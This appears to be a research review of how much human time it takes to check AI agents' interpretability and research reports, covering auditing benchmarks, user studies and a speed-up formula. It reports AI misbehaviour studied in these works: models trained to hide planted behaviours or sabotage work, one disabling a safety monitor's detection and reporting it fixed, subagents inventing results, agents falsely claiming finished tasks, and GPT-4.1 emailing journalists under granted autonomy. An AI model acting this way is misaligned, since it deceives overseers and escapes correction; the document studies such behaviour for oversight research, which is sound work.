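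The written descriptions matter more to a reviewer, and even the best models averaged less than 0.6 on them, where 0.5 means partly correct. The scoring was strict, because two language models judged each description and only the lower score counted. In the network that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, HyVE correctly reported that an attention head combines values from earlier positions, which are 1 for an x and 0 otherwise. But it also said that the head attends mainly to the x's, when it attends equally to every earlier position. A reviewer could suspect this error without running anything, because a head that attended only to x's would average only ones and output 1 whatever the fraction was.

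Task accuracy reached 83%, but an agent can sometimes work out the task from the examples alone. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, which ran on the same Claude model as HyVE but without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed activations, and in the remaining four it never loaded the network. A person would have to read the record of each run to find out which answers the agent had tested.

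### Most failures come during validation

HyVE's hypotheses usually followed from its observations. On a subset of 17 components, a human rater gave the three strongest models an average of 1.94 out of 2 on this criterion. The agent had more trouble with the next steps, designing a test and getting it to run. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, which human raters scored 1.71 out of 2 on average, but almost half of its code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests scored only 1.24.

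For the head that averages marks, the agent proposed replacing the head's output with its average value and seeing whether the network's answers got worse. That would show that the head matters, but it couldn't distinguish a head that attends equally to all positions from one that prefers x's. Checking whether a test can support its hypothesis is probably a good use of a reviewer's time, since an agent that writes a weak test may also accept the result.

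People find this judgement difficult too. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. (For marks on a three-point scale, they used a version that penalises near misses less.) Two graduate students rated the work of all four models on the 17 components:

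| What the raters judged | Between the two people | Between people and language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Role description | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Account of the whole task | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Whether the test suits the hypothesis | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The first two judgements use the answer key, and language models can make them about as well as people. The third is the one a reviewer must make without a key, and two trained people with written instructions often disagreed about it. Khan and colleagues decided not to use it as an official measure. They don't report how long any of the ratings took.

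### The addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. One of Khan's co-authors, Ziyu Yao, had helped publish the circuit in 2025, after the reported training cutoffs of the models HyVE uses, so those models are less likely to have memorized it. Three people rated each description, and the majority decided.

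| Model behind HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best task descriptions for the compiled networks and, by a narrow margin, the best role descriptions, but it got seven of ten components wrong on the real circuit. An agent's error rate on artificial circuits can therefore be a poor guide to how it does on a real one. Ten components is also a very small sample. If they are treated as independent trials, eight correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

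Gemini's main mistake was to treat a component as a cause because its output favoured the correct answer. Such a component may have little effect on accuracy. The output of Llama's last MLP layer, for example, strongly favours the correct sum, but removing the layer lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. A reviewer can check for this mistake by removing the component.

That simple check would fail for one of the attention heads, which is a backup like those in the Mary-and-John circuit. Claude first proposed that the head was a main route for the third number, but disabling it didn't reduce accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and disabled it together with two others that carry the same number, and accuracy fell sharply. In Khan and colleagues' own measurements, accuracy was 41% with the two stronger heads disabled and 12% with all three disabled.

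Nobody had designed this circuit, so Khan and colleagues had to establish the ten roles themselves, through interventions on 99 addition problems. They don't report how many hours this took, but it was the kind of manual research that agents are supposed to save. Checking each description was quick only because people had already done this work.

### Features an expert has already chosen

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) reverses the labelling task. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms, and has to find which of 131,072 features in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT best represents it. The agent writes test passages and sees which features they activate and how strongly. It can repeat this as often as it likes within an hour before submitting one feature. Ten agents each attempted 20 tasks three times.

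Software then compares the submitted feature with one that an expert chose. The selectivity score uses the AUROC, which is the probability that a random passage expressing the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random control passage does:

selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1).

The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 92.91 and the expert features scored 98.92, or AUROCs of about 0.965 and 0.995. For steering, GPT-4o rated how strongly the concept appeared in the model's output, from 0 to 4. The score is the gain in this rating over unsteered output or output steered in a random direction, whichever was rated higher, as a percentage of 4. The best agent, Grok 4.6, scored 31.47 and the expert features scored 57.75, or gains of about 1.3 and 2.3 points. Reviewers should therefore check claims about what a feature causes more carefully than claims about what activates it.

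Tan and colleagues report that agents often misread their own measurements. Claude Opus 5 submitted a "Portuguese" feature that had activated at 3.81 on a Portuguese passage and 4.50 on its English translation, and steering with the feature produced no Portuguese. For clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 chose a feature that activated at 70.25 on a medical history containing no symptoms, and treated this as negligible in its report. Both errors are visible in the agents' logs. An average investigation used about 82 passages, which a person could go through in about 40 minutes, assuming half a minute each. Someone who started with the control passage that had the highest activation would probably find both errors much sooner.

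Agents also ran good controls. While looking for a feature about cats, Opus 5 tested one candidate on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The candidate activated on both, so Opus 5 concluded that it responded to the letters c-a-t and rejected it.

The expert's choice serves as the reference answer, but it hasn't been proven correct. For the cat task, it comes from a public library of SAE features. For most other tasks, a fixed procedure retrieved candidates and verified them on 20 passages. The benchmark reuses those passages for scoring, which gives the expert features an advantage in selectivity. The steering comparison is also slightly uneven, because the expert features kept preset strengths while software chose the strengths for the agents' features using only five prompts.

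An agent can also submit a good feature that differs from the expert's. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature that separated the test passages perfectly and scored 88.75 on steering, compared with 85.00 for the expert's. But its overall score was only 64.2, compared with 95.0 for the expert's, because a third score measures how strongly the feature activates relative to the rest of the SAE. On that measure, the expert's feature ranked 13th on average and Sol's about 643rd. Someone who only wants to make the model write Portuguese could use either feature. Like a low label score, a low score on this test is a reason to examine the feature, but it doesn't show that the agent was wrong.

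### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers can be surer of at least part of the answer when they have trained a hidden behaviour into the model themselves. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents that its researchers tested on such models. One agent investigated a model with a secret goal, using conversation, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. It found the goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. The success rate rose to 42% when additional software combined many parallel investigations. Three of four human teams had previously solved the same problem.

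Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each model to look for anything worrying. Anthropic reports that the agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. In the process, it produced many potentially concerning transcripts "which a human must review". Anthropic's post does not give the number of transcripts people read or how long they took to read them. These results are from July 2025, and newer models may well do better.

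Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, each in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they trained two copies on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the copies to avoid admitting the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each of the 56 copies 16 times with each set of tools.

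The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had a second model write many openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Interpretability tools helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

A run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. If every run returned ten guesses and each successful run had exactly one match, a reviewer would have to check about 17 guesses per planted behaviour found even at a 58% success rate, and about 28 at 35.5%. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model compare the guesses with an answer key, so they report no human time for this step. Without a key, someone would have to investigate each guess.

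Some of the guesses that don't match the answer key are true. Llama already had quirks before Sheshadri and colleagues planted new ones, and they didn't remove the original ones. An agent that correctly reported an original quirk would be marked wrong, because the key lists only the planted ones.

Other guesses come from misleading tools. One tool steered the target toward honesty, but the steered model often falsely admitted to misconduct. Agents followed up on these admissions, and their success rate dropped to 22.3%, well below that of agents without the tool. Other agents could read summaries from Petri, an automated tool that tests models for bad behaviour. They asked the target about a third as many questions as the default agent did, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries directly described one planted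 behaviour, becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

That last mistake would matter to a reviewer because an enthusiastic reply can look sycophantic, so the transcripts would seem to support the claim. To tell the two apart, the reviewer would have to check whether the model also agrees with false statements, and whether its enthusiasm depends on what the user says or only on the length of the conversation.

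When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they said that "verifying evidence is harder than surfacing it". In the current version of the paper, they instead say that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy and coming up with the right hypothesis is hard. If that holds for people as well as agents, a reviewer who receives a specific claim has the easier part of the job. But the claim applies only to hypotheses precise enough to test, and they didn't time anyone checking one.

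### Confirming a reported behaviour

After using its interpretability tools, one of the agents in Anthropic's post suspected that a model recommended bottled water too often. The agent asked the model for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. The agent wrote "BINGO!" and treated its suspicion as confirmed. But a single answer can't show that a model recommends bottled water too often, since an ordinary model might also mention water.

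A reviewer can start by running the agent's own prompts several times. If the behaviour never reappears, the original may have been a fluke or the product of an unusual conversation. If it does reappear, the reviewer still needs to measure how often it occurs on new prompts and compare that with a control model. Sheshadri and colleagues did this to confirm that their training had worked. Their software generated scenarios designed to bring out each behaviour, and a language model scored the responses from 0 to 10. For each model, the researchers counted how many of 50 responses scored at least 5 and compared the result with Llama before the training.

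Suppose that a model mentions bottled water in 20 of 50 answers about travel and the control does so in 5 of 50. The difference is 30 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of

0.40 − 0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/50 + 0.1 × 0.9/50),

or about 14 to 46 points. That is good evidence of a real difference, although its size is uncertain. Software can generate and score all 100 answers. If a person then read 20 of them at a minute each, to make sure the scoring was sensible, the human part would take about 20 minutes. At that speed, checking the 17 guesses for each behaviour found would take nearly six hours. Writing the prompts and investigating odd results would add to this.

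Some behaviours appear only under certain conditions, so the prompts must include those conditions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. Such a model would look the same as the control on fifty requests for feedback that didn't mention Anthropic. The reviewer should give both models the same piece of work twice, once from a user at Anthropic and once from a user at another company. If the claim is correct, the affiliation will change the feedback much more in the suspect model than in the control.

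The training data can add further evidence. In this case, one tool got the models to write messages as if they were users, and many of these users claimed to work at Anthropic, which suggested that the training conversations contained such claims. Someone with access to those conversations could search for the claims and read a few matches. Finding them would help explain the behaviour, but the reviewer would still need to test the model, because a model may not learn everything in its training data. Finding no matches wouldn't refute a behaviour that the reviewer had already measured.

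An agent can also build the test. Anthropic's third agent writes evaluations for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs the evaluation correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, so for these a negative result from an automatic test is weak evidence that the original report was wrong.

### A blind audit with a two-hour limit

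Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) give one of the few figures for human time in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions had no such training. Petri, run as it would be before a new model's release, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. A researcher who normally does this job at Anthropic then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs.

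He got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. Random guessing would succeed one time in 32, or one time in ten for someone who knew that there were three saboteurs. The transcripts are stronger evidence than the score. In one transcript, a model that had to repair a crashing safety monitor instead made the monitor's detection functions return nothing, then reported that the problem was fixed.

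Two hours for 2,100 transcripts is less than 3.5 seconds each, so he can have read only a small part of them. He worked through those with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour, but Treutlein and colleagues don't say how many he opened. The two hours were a limit set in advance, so they aren't comparable with the average of 2.2 hours that Bai and colleagues measured for reviews of whole interpretability projects.

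The agent's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent's scores and summaries for individual transcripts were almost always right, but the other two saboteurs' average scores were no higher than the harmless models', and the overall summary left out their sabotage. A reviewer who read only that summary would have saved most of the two hours but missed two saboteurs. Sorting the transcripts by score and reading from the top worked much better.

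One of the harmless models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and the auditor couldn't find a second clear example in the time he had. In a real audit, someone would spend more time following this up. Both harmless models behaved worse than the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. If they had behaved as well as it did, the averages alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. The choice of control can therefore determine whether a check takes minutes or requires a person to read transcripts.

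This test was easy in one respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and some wrote openly about their aim in their reasoning. If a model made its work only slightly worse, no single transcript would prove sabotage. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues haven't seen their agents do this effectively.

### When there is no answer key

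In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. An auditing agent produced thousands of simulated conversations, and people assessed them with the help of summaries written by Claude. Bowman and colleagues call this assessment the most labour-intensive part of the work but don't report how many hours it took. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, about 52,000 turns in total. Reading all of them at an assumed ten seconds per turn would take about 144 hours.

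Summaries avoid most of that reading, but they can omit details that change the meaning of a finding. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought, found that luxury hotels were getting far more water than the slums, and emailed journalists about it. The auditing agent had told GPT-4.1 that it had full autonomy, and had later slipped a file of press contacts into the results of an unrelated command. Bowman and colleagues call that addition "somewhat gratuitous". Without these details, the model would appear to have leaked the information on its own initiative. To find out how much the file mattered, a reviewer would have to notice it in a long transcript and rerun the scenario without it.

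A real model also has no version known to be free of faults. A reviewer can compare it with an earlier version or another company's model, but these may have the same faults. Almost every model in the exercise was sycophantic to some degree. Bowman and colleagues warn that their scores have no absolute meaning because they depend on which situations the agent tried. Two reviewers could reproduce the same transcripts and still disagree about whether the model has a problem.

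A report of "nothing found" is harder to check, because it gives the reviewer no transcript to rerun. Its value depends on how often the agent would have found something. If p is the prior chance that a model has a hidden behaviour and s is the share of such behaviours the agent finds, and if it raises no false alarms, then

P(behaviour | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

If p is 10% and s is 58%, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, a clean report lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 4.5%. On the models that Sheshadri and colleagues found hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, which would lower the chance only to about 8%. They point out that nobody knows which of their training methods best resembles how a future model might acquire a hidden behaviour, so a reviewer can't tell which success rate to use.

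A clean report can also take longer to verify than a positive one, because the AuditBench agent returns ten guesses even when it has found nothing. A reviewer can stop after confirming one harmful behaviour, but has to reject all ten guesses before concluding that the agent found none. At 20 minutes per guess, that takes more than three hours.

More testing helps if the behaviour is merely rare. As with feature labels, 300 prompts have about a 95% chance of catching something that happens 1% of the time, while 50 have only about a 40% chance. But more prompts won't reveal a behaviour if none of them includes its trigger, and a model that can recognise a test may behave well until the test is over.

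A reviewer can still check how thorough the search was by reading the agent's log to see which situations it tried and looking for obvious gaps, such as a failure to vary who the user claims to be. The reviewer can also have the agent audit a few models with planted behaviours under the same conditions, without telling it which ones they are. If the agent misses most of the planted behaviours, its failure to find anything in the real model is only weak evidence that nothing is there. If it finds them all, that failure is some evidence that the real model has no similar behaviours, but much weaker evidence about behaviours nobody thought to plant.

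## How people review agent work outside interpretability

Researchers have used agents that browse the web, write papers and write code to study three questions that audits of planted behaviours leave largely unanswered: how often reviewers accept false reports, whether a better display of the evidence would help, and what happens when reports arrive faster than people can read them. Their findings apply to interpretability to varying degrees, because checking a museum's ticket prices, for example, is very different from checking a claim about an attention head.

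### Errors that reviewers miss

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and could follow its steps through text and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained only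 two.

Participants found the step-by-step text long and repetitive, so the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand for the second study: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. They also took longest with the checklist, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half with the others. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

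The participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers are probably more useful than the percentages. They often said the agent had approached the task sensibly; one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". Reviewers of interpretability reports can easily make the same mistake, because an agent can describe a sensible patching experiment while its code patches the wrong head.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, with about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

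| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when the participant caught the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The counts in the table are derived from the published percentages and averages. By these counts, participants caught the same number of errors with both displays, and the whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. Participants who caught an error did so 41 seconds sooner on average with the new display, but the 95% interval for this effect includes zero. The interval for the increase in confidence after a missed error barely excludes zero.

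Some of that misplaced confidence may have arisen because the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick. Software that built a checklist from an interpretability agent's report would have the same fault. Listing assumptions seems more promising. If the acronym report had listed "used only the first 20 examples" as an assumption, its reviewer would have known what to question. But the agent would have to disclose the assumption, or other software would have to find it in the code.

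Participants missed 46% of the errors, which is too uncertain a figure to apply to an expert who spends two hours on a circuit. It does show how much a modest miss rate matters. Suppose that one report in five is false, and that a reviewer accepts every sound report and 46% of the false ones. The share of accepted reports that are false is then

0.2 × 0.46 / (0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8) ≈ 10%.

The review has halved the error rate, but someone who treats every accepted report as settled will still be wrong one time in ten.

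### Two papers that experts rejected

The reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had far more expertise and no five-minute limit. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model credits for each of two research questions from unpublished papers. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights could control separate traits of its persona. The other was how to use the internals of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, to detect when its accuracy drops on new data. Both questions concern what happens inside a network, so the reviews are a better guide to interpretability than the browser studies.

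One author from each original paper read the agent's finished paper and filled in a conference review form. David Africa gave the persona paper a 2 out of 6, and Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper a 1. Both complained that the writing made it hard to tell what the agent had found, even though the researchers had already asked for a clearer rewrite.

Nguyen noticed that the main text and an appendix described different statistical tests for raising the alarm. Depending on which was right, the detector was either identical to an earlier method or a fraction of a different one. He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a competing method when the original code was public.

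Africa objected to how the agent measured traits. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait, so a model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. The agent had also compared its weight changes with random directions but not with the changes that ordinary instruction training produces, so some of the structure it reported might be common to any fine-tuning.

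Rerunning the agent's code would not have revealed any of these faults. Only an expert who knows the earlier methods and the usual controls can find them by reading.

Nguyen's knowledge also made one part of the review easier. He knew from his own work that the internal signals the agent had tried don't work, so he accepted that narrow result but rejected the general claim the agent drew from it. A reviewer without his experience would have had to test the signals or trust the agent's report.

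The two rejections therefore don't mean that every finding in the papers was wrong. Africa thought it significant that a model could adopt a misaligned style without taking misaligned actions. Someone who needed individual findings rather than a publishable paper might have kept both results.

Other members of the team read the agents' raw model calls and all their committed code. They found five cases in which a subagent, a helper that the main agent started, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its subagents, caught all five before the final draft. The team did not report how many hours this reading took.

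The reviews weren't blind, and both reviewers had already answered the same question themselves. Africa remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a standard an outside reviewer wouldn't have applied. Another expert may also reach a different verdict. When NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The scores here, 1 and 2 out of 6, are probably too low for such disagreement to matter, but many interpretability reports will be closer to the borderline.

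### What happens when agents outpace reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the shared code. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 average of 21.2.

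Across the company, the number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did more review work even though the percentages fell. The number of changes that received a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.67), while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11 ≈ 9). The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month, and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

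In a study by He and colleagues, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to a decision than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This is elapsed time, including nights and waiting. The study didn't measure reviewers' working hours.

The queue for thorough review grew. Before the increase in volume, the slowest tenth of merged changes with a written comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across the whole company fell sooner, mainly because more changes bypassed this queue.

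Despite the lighter review, the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that a merge rate means little once approval is easier. Reversals are better evidence, because faulty software often breaks something that people use. A false description of an attention head may break nothing, so nobody has a reason to withdraw it. The growth of the queue is therefore a better guide to interpretability than the apparent stability of quality.

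Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' changes merge faster on average than people's, perhaps because they are narrower, but that changes from four of the five agents drew more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people made with AI closed without an explicit review, which would also shorten delays.

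*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines repositories used for AI research and development, which are closer to interpretability code. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Reviewers had looked at only about half of these contributors' changes in early 2024, before any AI use was detectable, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

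None of these numbers shows how long the review queue for interpretability findings would be. The median change at He and colleagues' company was 61 lines long, whereas Bai and colleagues' reviewers checked whole research projects. But an interpretability team whose agents tripled their output would face the same choice between longer delays and lighter review, unless it found more reviewers.

### Which checks could replace some of the review

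The company filled the gap with AI reviewers, which *Autonomous Research Agents* places among the weaker checks. Its proposed ranking has formal verifiers, such as proof-checking software, at the top, followed by executable tests and physical measurements. The bottom band contains human judgement, weak signals and the opinions of AI models.

A single interpretability report can contain claims at several of these levels:

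| Claim | Usual check | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about attention holds | Proof-checking software | Top |
| Removing head X lowers accuracy | Running the intervention again | Executable test |
| A label fits a feature | A language model's detection score | Model opinion, near the bottom |
| "Copies names" describes head X correctly | A person weighing the evidence | Human judgement, bottom band |

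People can easily rank detection scores too high, because the scores are exact percentages and look like test results. As a warning about model opinions, the survey cites ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on GPT-4. When GPT-4 evaluated ChemCrow's output, it couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

Interventions on a network are stronger evidence because the network's response doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. They resemble the experiments of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds. The robots did mix and heat the ingredients, but other scientists later questioned whether A-Lab had identified the products correctly. Similarly, an agent can measure a real patching effect and still describe head X incorrectly.

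Human judgement ranks low because people are inconsistent and miss things, as the browser studies show. But a strong check is useful only for claims it can test. Nguyen learned without an executable test that the agent's detector duplicated earlier work. A team short of reviewers could leave reruns and interventions to software and have people review descriptions, controls and general conclusions.

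Even that division of labour requires records that many research systems don't provide. Code is available for 83% of the 24 runnable systems in the survey, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run are available for only 38%, so reviewers often can't check for selective reporting.

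## How far review time limits the gain from automation

A simple formula shows how many human hours an agent saves. Let H be the hours a person needs to produce a finding by hand. Let s be the set-up time, meaning the hours a person spends preparing the agent for one report. Let r be the hours spent reviewing that report, and q the yield, the share of reports that survive review. A team has to set up and review 1/q reports for every one it accepts, so

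human hours per accepted finding = (s + r)/q

speed-up = qH/(s + r).

A speed-up of 2 means the same human hours produce twice as many findings. If the speed-up is below 1, the agent takes more human time than it saves.

### Large findings and small ones

Only the review time, r, has a measured value. Bai and colleagues recorded 2.3 hours for an average open-ended project. If set-up takes one hour and half the reports pass, each accepted finding takes (1 + 2.3)/0.5 = 6.6 hours.

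| Review time per report | Hours per accepted finding | Speed-up if H is 4 hours | Speed-up if H is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 hours | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 hours | 3.0 | 1.3 | 13.3 |
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |

Each agent report takes 3.3 hours of human time, one for set-up and 2.3 for review. For a person who could produce the finding by hand in four hours, the agent saves time only if more than 3.3/4 = 82.5% of its reports pass. Cutting review to half an hour removes 78% of the review time but only doubles the speed-up, because the set-up hour remains. Even if review took no time and made no errors, the speed-up couldn't exceed qH/s, where q is the share of reports that pass, H is the time needed to produce the finding by hand, and s is the set-up time.

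One hour of set-up may be too little for an open question. Goodfire says its researchers now spend more time planning, writing down their reasoning and gathering context for agents. Much of that context is in Slack threads or in the memories of people who know which ideas have failed. Current agents also lack long-term memory, so someone may have to supply the context again for the next experiment. By contrast, an hour of preparation can serve thousands of feature labels.

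The 40-hour column is probably too optimistic, because r and q are unlikely to stay the same as projects get larger. The 2.3 hours came from small circuit studies, and experts who reviewed larger projects took days. Agents also seem to be less reliable on harder tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites an extreme case in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks 29% of the time. If a 200-hour project needs 16 hours of review and only a quarter of the reports pass, the speed-up is about 3, compared with 30 under the earlier values of r and q.

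The four-hour column may understate the gain from automation, because the formula includes no review time for work done by hand. Bai and colleagues' reviewers spent an average of 3.35 hours on each human-written repository. If a finding that took four hours by hand also needed that much review, and passed, it would take 7.35 hours in total, slightly more than the 6.6 hours with the agent.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes an informal poll in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that provides a rough check on these figures. Around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If a team can do the same work with 75–90% of its people, each person is about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive, far less than 6 times. However, the poll covered all of the teams'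 work, and agents have improved since.

### What happens to the queue

If each report takes 2.3 hours to review, a team with 20 review hours a week can get through eight or nine reports and accept about four. Those numbers stay the same whether its agents write ten reports a week or a thousand.

If each review took half an hour, the team could review 40 reports and accept 20. But setting up the experiments for those 40 reports would take 40 hours, so the shortage would move from reviewers to the people preparing the experiments.

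Extra reports are useful if someone can pick out the good ones with little effort. A filter that raised the pass rate from 50% to 75% would increase the number accepted from about four a week to six or seven. But reports that nobody reads still take time to set up. If a person spends an hour setting up each of four reports and then reviews only the best one, even a perfect filter reduces the time per accepted finding only to 4 + 2.3 = 6.3 hours. A filter therefore saves much more time when one set-up serves several agents.

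### Missed errors make the agent look faster

The figures so far assume that reviewers reject every false report. If instead half the reports are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, then out of 100 reports they accept 50 sound ones and 20 false ones, so about 29% of the accepted findings are wrong. The 60% is an assumption, but it is close to what the studies found. Bai and colleagues' reviewers found 63% of the known faults, and people checking a browser agent caught 54% of its wrong answers.

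The reviewers in this example accept 70 reports instead of 50, so the apparent human time per finding falls from 6.6 hours to 4.7. For a 40-hour finding, the apparent speed-up rises from 6.1 times to 8.5 times. If the reviewers caught only 30% of false reports, the apparent time would fall to 3.9 hours, but 41% of accepted findings would be wrong. A team that counted accepted reports per hour would mistake careless review for progress. The human time per *sound* finding is still 6.6 hours, but the team can't calculate it without an independent estimate of how many errors its reviewers miss.

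Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers train agents by rewarding research that human judges approve of, the agents learn to avoid the errors judges notice and may keep the ones they don't. They don't measure this effect, but their argument is a reason to keep testing reviewers with known errors as agents change.

A second review would help if the second reviewer noticed errors that the first one missed. A second reviewer who independently caught 60% of the remaining false reports would reduce the share of wrong findings from 29% to 14%. Rereading the 70 accepted reports would take another 161 hours. This would raise the time spent per sound finding to 9.8 hours, so a finding that would otherwise take 40 hours would be only about four times faster.

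### Is checking easier than producing?

Leike thinks evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. He gave his reasons in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* in 2022, when OpenAI planned to automate alignment research. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they couldn't play well, and customers can compare phones they couldn't build. His most relevant example is academic review. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Yet two committees that judged the same NeurIPS submissions agreed on 77% of decisions.

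Chance alone would produce much of that agreement. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is then about 0.39, close to the 0.37 for Khan and colleagues' two raters when they judged whether an agent's test suited its hypothesis. Two committees can also agree because both overlooked the same bug. The 12 hours are how long reviewers choose to spend on a paper, and finding its errors may take far longer.

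Leike also argues that if alignment research were as hard to check as to produce, human researchers would already be in trouble, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. He allows two exceptions. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to check. Also, if a reviewer suspects that code is dangerous and can't run it, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In the formula, r would then be about as large as H.

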